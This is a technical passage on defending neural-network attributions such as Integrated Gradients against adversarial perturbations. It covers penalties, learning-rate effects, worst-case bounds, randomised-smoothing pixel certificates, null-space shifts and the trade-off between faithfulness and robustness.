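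The penalty also doesn't directly measure how much an explanation with a fixed baseline changes. Suppose the loss were the kink function $9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2)$. With $(1.01, 1)$ as the baseline, the attributions at $(1, 1.01)$ are $(-0.005, 0.005)$, so moving between these points contributes only 0.01 to the penalty. The most that any move of up to 0.01 per feature can contribute is 0.09. But with a zero baseline, moving from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$ changes the two attributions by a total of 18.1 in absolute value. The penalty still helps indirectly, because it discourages the steep gradients that make such a large change possible.

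In 2022, Wang and Kong, in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall’s Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, compared the two explanations directly, using a black baseline for both. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big).$$

The training is meant to preserve the ranking of the features, but rank correlation has no useful gradient, so a network cannot train on it directly. A theorem justifies using cosine similarity instead. If a list of non-negative attributions is changed by repeatedly swapping two entries or shrinking one, and its cosine similarity to the original explanation never rises, then its expected rank correlation with the original cannot rise either.

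The expectation averages over possible original explanations with positive entries, so the opposite can happen in individual cases. For example, reordering negligible features can lower the rank correlation a lot while hardly changing the cosine similarity.

The results were mixed. Wang and Kong added the penalty to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also keeps the predictions for $x$ and $\tilde x$ similar. This raised the rank correlation after an attack from 0.21 to 0.45 on MNIST and from 0.26 to 0.66 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.690 to 0.694 on CIFAR-10. Adding the penalty to standard adversarial training on MNIST lowered the correlation from 0.18 to 0.16. One possible reason is that, to save time, they reused perturbations designed to change the prediction instead of searching for those that change the explanation most.

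### The learning rate

Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, object that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and may lead to an arms race. In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed training with a higher learning rate instead, which takes much less computation.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. Suppose that near a minimum the loss depends on some weight $w$ as $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step lands further from the minimum than the last, so training cannot settle there. A high learning rate therefore rules out sharply curved minima.

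This curvature is with respect to the weights, while explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two using a known inequality between a network's sensitivity to its weights and its sensitivity to its input. They conclude that a higher learning rate should reduce the input curvature on average, assuming, among other things, that training is close to convergence.

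They compared this approach with standard training and five alternatives. They measured sensitivity by scaling each explanation to length 1 and searching for the perturbation that moved it furthest, so 0 means no change and 2 is the largest possible change. The results below are for ResNet-50 on Imagenette.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity: plain gradient | Sensitivity: IG | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
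| Standard training | 77% | 0.61 | 0.10 | Standard |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.04 | Standard |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | Standard |
| Penalty on steep input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 0.08 | About 4 times standard |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.04 | Extra forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.16 | Extra forward and backward pass |
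| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.05 | Standard |

Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights that still work well when changed slightly. It made the plain gradient more stable but IG less stable. The high learning rate halved IG's sensitivity and raised accuracy without extra computation. That sensitivity varies a lot between images, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06 on this network.

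IG was already quite stable in this test. A sensitivity of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees between the two explanations, compared with about 36 degrees for the plain gradient. But the attack may have been too weak to find the largest changes. It took only ten steps, and it chose each step using the second derivatives of the log-probabilities. In a ReLU network, these derivatives reflect the curvature of softmax but not the kinks, so the attack had no information about which direction would shift a kink. The ReLU networks may therefore be less stable than the table suggests.

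The attack also hardly had to preserve the output. Changing the log-probabilities by a distance of 100 reduced its score by only 0.01.

### Bounds on the worst change

Training can make explanations more stable on average, but a user may want to know how far one particular explanation could move. The bound by Wang and Kong (2023) is $\xi\varepsilon$ for a perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, where $\xi$ is the largest singular value of the matrix $J$ of the attributions' derivatives. For the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 100(x_1-x_2)x_3$ at $(1,1,0)$ with a zero baseline,

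$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 50 \\ 0 & 1 & -50 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\xi$ is about 70.7. The perturbation $(-0.01, -0.01, 0.02)$ has length 0.0245, so the bound is 1.73. The actual change in the attributions has length 1.40.

If the budget $\varepsilon$ applies to each feature separately, the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} \lvert (J^\top J)_{ij}\rvert} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ this gives 1.44 in the example, compared with 2.45 for the simpler bound $\sqrt n\,\xi\varepsilon$. Wang and Kong also convert either bound into an angle. If the attributions can change by at most $T$, the explanation can turn by at most $\arcsin(T/\lVert\mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert)$, provided $T \le \lVert\mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert$. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, attacks with a budget of 0.1 per feature turned the explanation by 23 degrees on average, and the average bound was 35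 degrees.

The bound assumes that the attributions change linearly within the budget and that the model has second derivatives. Wang and Kong therefore replaced ReLU with softplus in ReLU networks, so the bound does not cover jumps at the kinks of the original network. Some attacked images exceeded the bound, so Wang and Kong also measured the actual change in the worst direction under the linear approximation, and raised the bound if that change was larger. No attacked image exceeded the corrected bound, but it is a good estimate rather than a guarantee because a different direction could still be worse.

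### Certifying individual pixels

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without assuming anything about the network's curvature. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each pixel of a heatmap.

1. They make 100 copies of the image with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$ and compute a heatmap for each.
2. In every heatmap, they mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
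3. They certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark with a probability above $\tau = 0.75$. Otherwise they abstain.

The certified mark stays the same for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10 .$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.674$ means that 75% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above its mean. Perturbing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. A shift of length $R$ can at worst reduce the probability of the more common mark from 75% to 50%, so a shorter shift leaves it in the majority. The method estimates the probability from samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

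The certificate covers only this majority mark. The attribution's sign can change, and its size can change as long as the pixel usually stays in the same group.

The radius is also small compared with the perturbations that published attacks allow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, as Ghorbani's attack allows, gives a length of 12.2.

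Even at this radius, Anani and colleagues could certify close to 0% of the pixels in IG heatmaps of the input to a ResNet-18. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, were the most certifiable methods for input heatmaps. A share near zero shows that, for most pixels, random noise alone often changes which group they belong to. It doesn't prove that an attack within the radius exists. All the methods were more robust when they explained the network's last spatial layer, but those heatmaps are much coarser.

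### Defences against null-space shifts

β-smoothing does nothing to prevent a null-space attack, because it leaves the first layer's weights $W$ alone. A shift $u$ with $Wu = 0$ is just as invisible to the smoothed network, and it changes each attribution by $u_i$ times the smoothed average gradient. Averaging IG over noisy copies doesn't help either, since every copy shifts by the same $u$.

Chen and colleagues' penalty includes null-space shifts. The gradient of the loss is constant along such a shift, so feature $i$ contributes $\lvert u_i\,\partial\ell/\partial x_i\rvert$. But the effect of the attack depends on the average gradient of the score between the baseline and the input, which can be large even when the loss is almost flat at the input, as it is for confident, correct predictions. Wang and Kong's penalty compares the right explanations, but their perturbations come from attacks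 on predictions. The gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the null space, so following it does not move the input along that space.

Wang and Kong's bound covers null-space shifts without assuming linearity, because a shift of any size changes the explanation by exactly $u \odot \bar G$. Pixel certificates also cover these shifts, but only within their small radius.

A more direct defence is to remove the null-space part of the input before explaining it. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects an input onto the directions the first layer responds to, so that $WP = W$ and $Pu = 0$ for every null-space shift. Applying $P$ to both the input and the baseline leaves their scores the same and gives the attributions

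$$P(x - x') \odot \bar G .$$

These attributions still add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. A null-space shift cannot change them, so the defence blocks all exact null-space attacks.

However, it can also remove what makes the explanation useful. For $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with a zero baseline, it replaces the input $(3,1)$ by $(2,2)$ and reports the attributions $(2,2)$, although the first feature contributed 3. In any model with a single first-layer neuron, including logistic regression, the attributions become

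$$\big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2} .$$

Every loan applicant would get the same percentage for income and the same percentage for debt, whatever they earned or owed.

The loss is smaller in wider layers. In ViT-base with 16 by 16 patches, the projection removes only 2 of 768 dimensions per patch, but a null-space attack has very few directions to use there anyway. The projection also does not remove shifts that barely change the first layer's output or shifts that affect only inactive ReLU neurons.

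### Stable but uninformative explanations

A method can make an explanation stable by removing information from it, as the projection does. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations without further changes. For other models, they show that combining the model with a smoothing kernel makes the explanations strictly more robust, but they argue that it also makes them less faithful.

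Smoothing can make an attribution less accurate about the effect of removing a feature, as the kink function shows. At $(1.01, 1)$, IG gives $x_2$ an attribution of −4, while the smoothed version with $\beta = 1$ gives it 0.49. Resetting $x_2$ to its baseline value of 0 raises the score by exactly 4, so the IG attribution matches the effect of removing the feature and the smoothed attribution has the wrong sign. But raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.5 increases the score from 1.05 to 3.46, which is consistent with the sign of the smoothed attribution and not with that of the IG attribution.

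Anani and colleagues found a more extreme case in plain-gradient heatmaps computed at the last layer of a ResNet-18. A very high share of the pixels were certified because the heatmaps formed almost the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers put four photographs side by side, the heatmaps identified the one containing the target class no better than chance. Deleting the highlighted pixels still made the network's confidence drop sharply, so the heatmaps would have scored well on a common test of faithfulness.

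This counts against a strong reading of *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes a narrower and more convincing argument. It measures infidelity by how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to perturbations, and takes the worst case over nearby inputs. If the explanation changes much more across those inputs than the model's responses do, at least one of the explanations must predict the responses badly, so the worst-case infidelity cannot be small. Making the explanation more stable can then also make it more faithful. The argument is weaker at a kink, where the model's responses do change.

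Experiments with MeTFA, another smoothing method, are consistent with this. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but raised it considerably on measures that also account for noise. The paper introduced the second set of measures itself, and a smoothing method is likely to do well on them.

The apparent size of the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness depends on how faithfulness is measured. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness can amount to checking how closely an explanation matches the model's gradient. IG is at a disadvantage on that measure even before smoothing, because it multiplies an average gradient by the displacement. The paper recommends choosing the balance between faithfulness and robustness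 for each task. A developer looking for faults in a network may want to see that a feature's attribution jumps from 5 to −4 at a kink, while a rejected loan applicant may benefit more from an explanation that also holds for slightly different applications.
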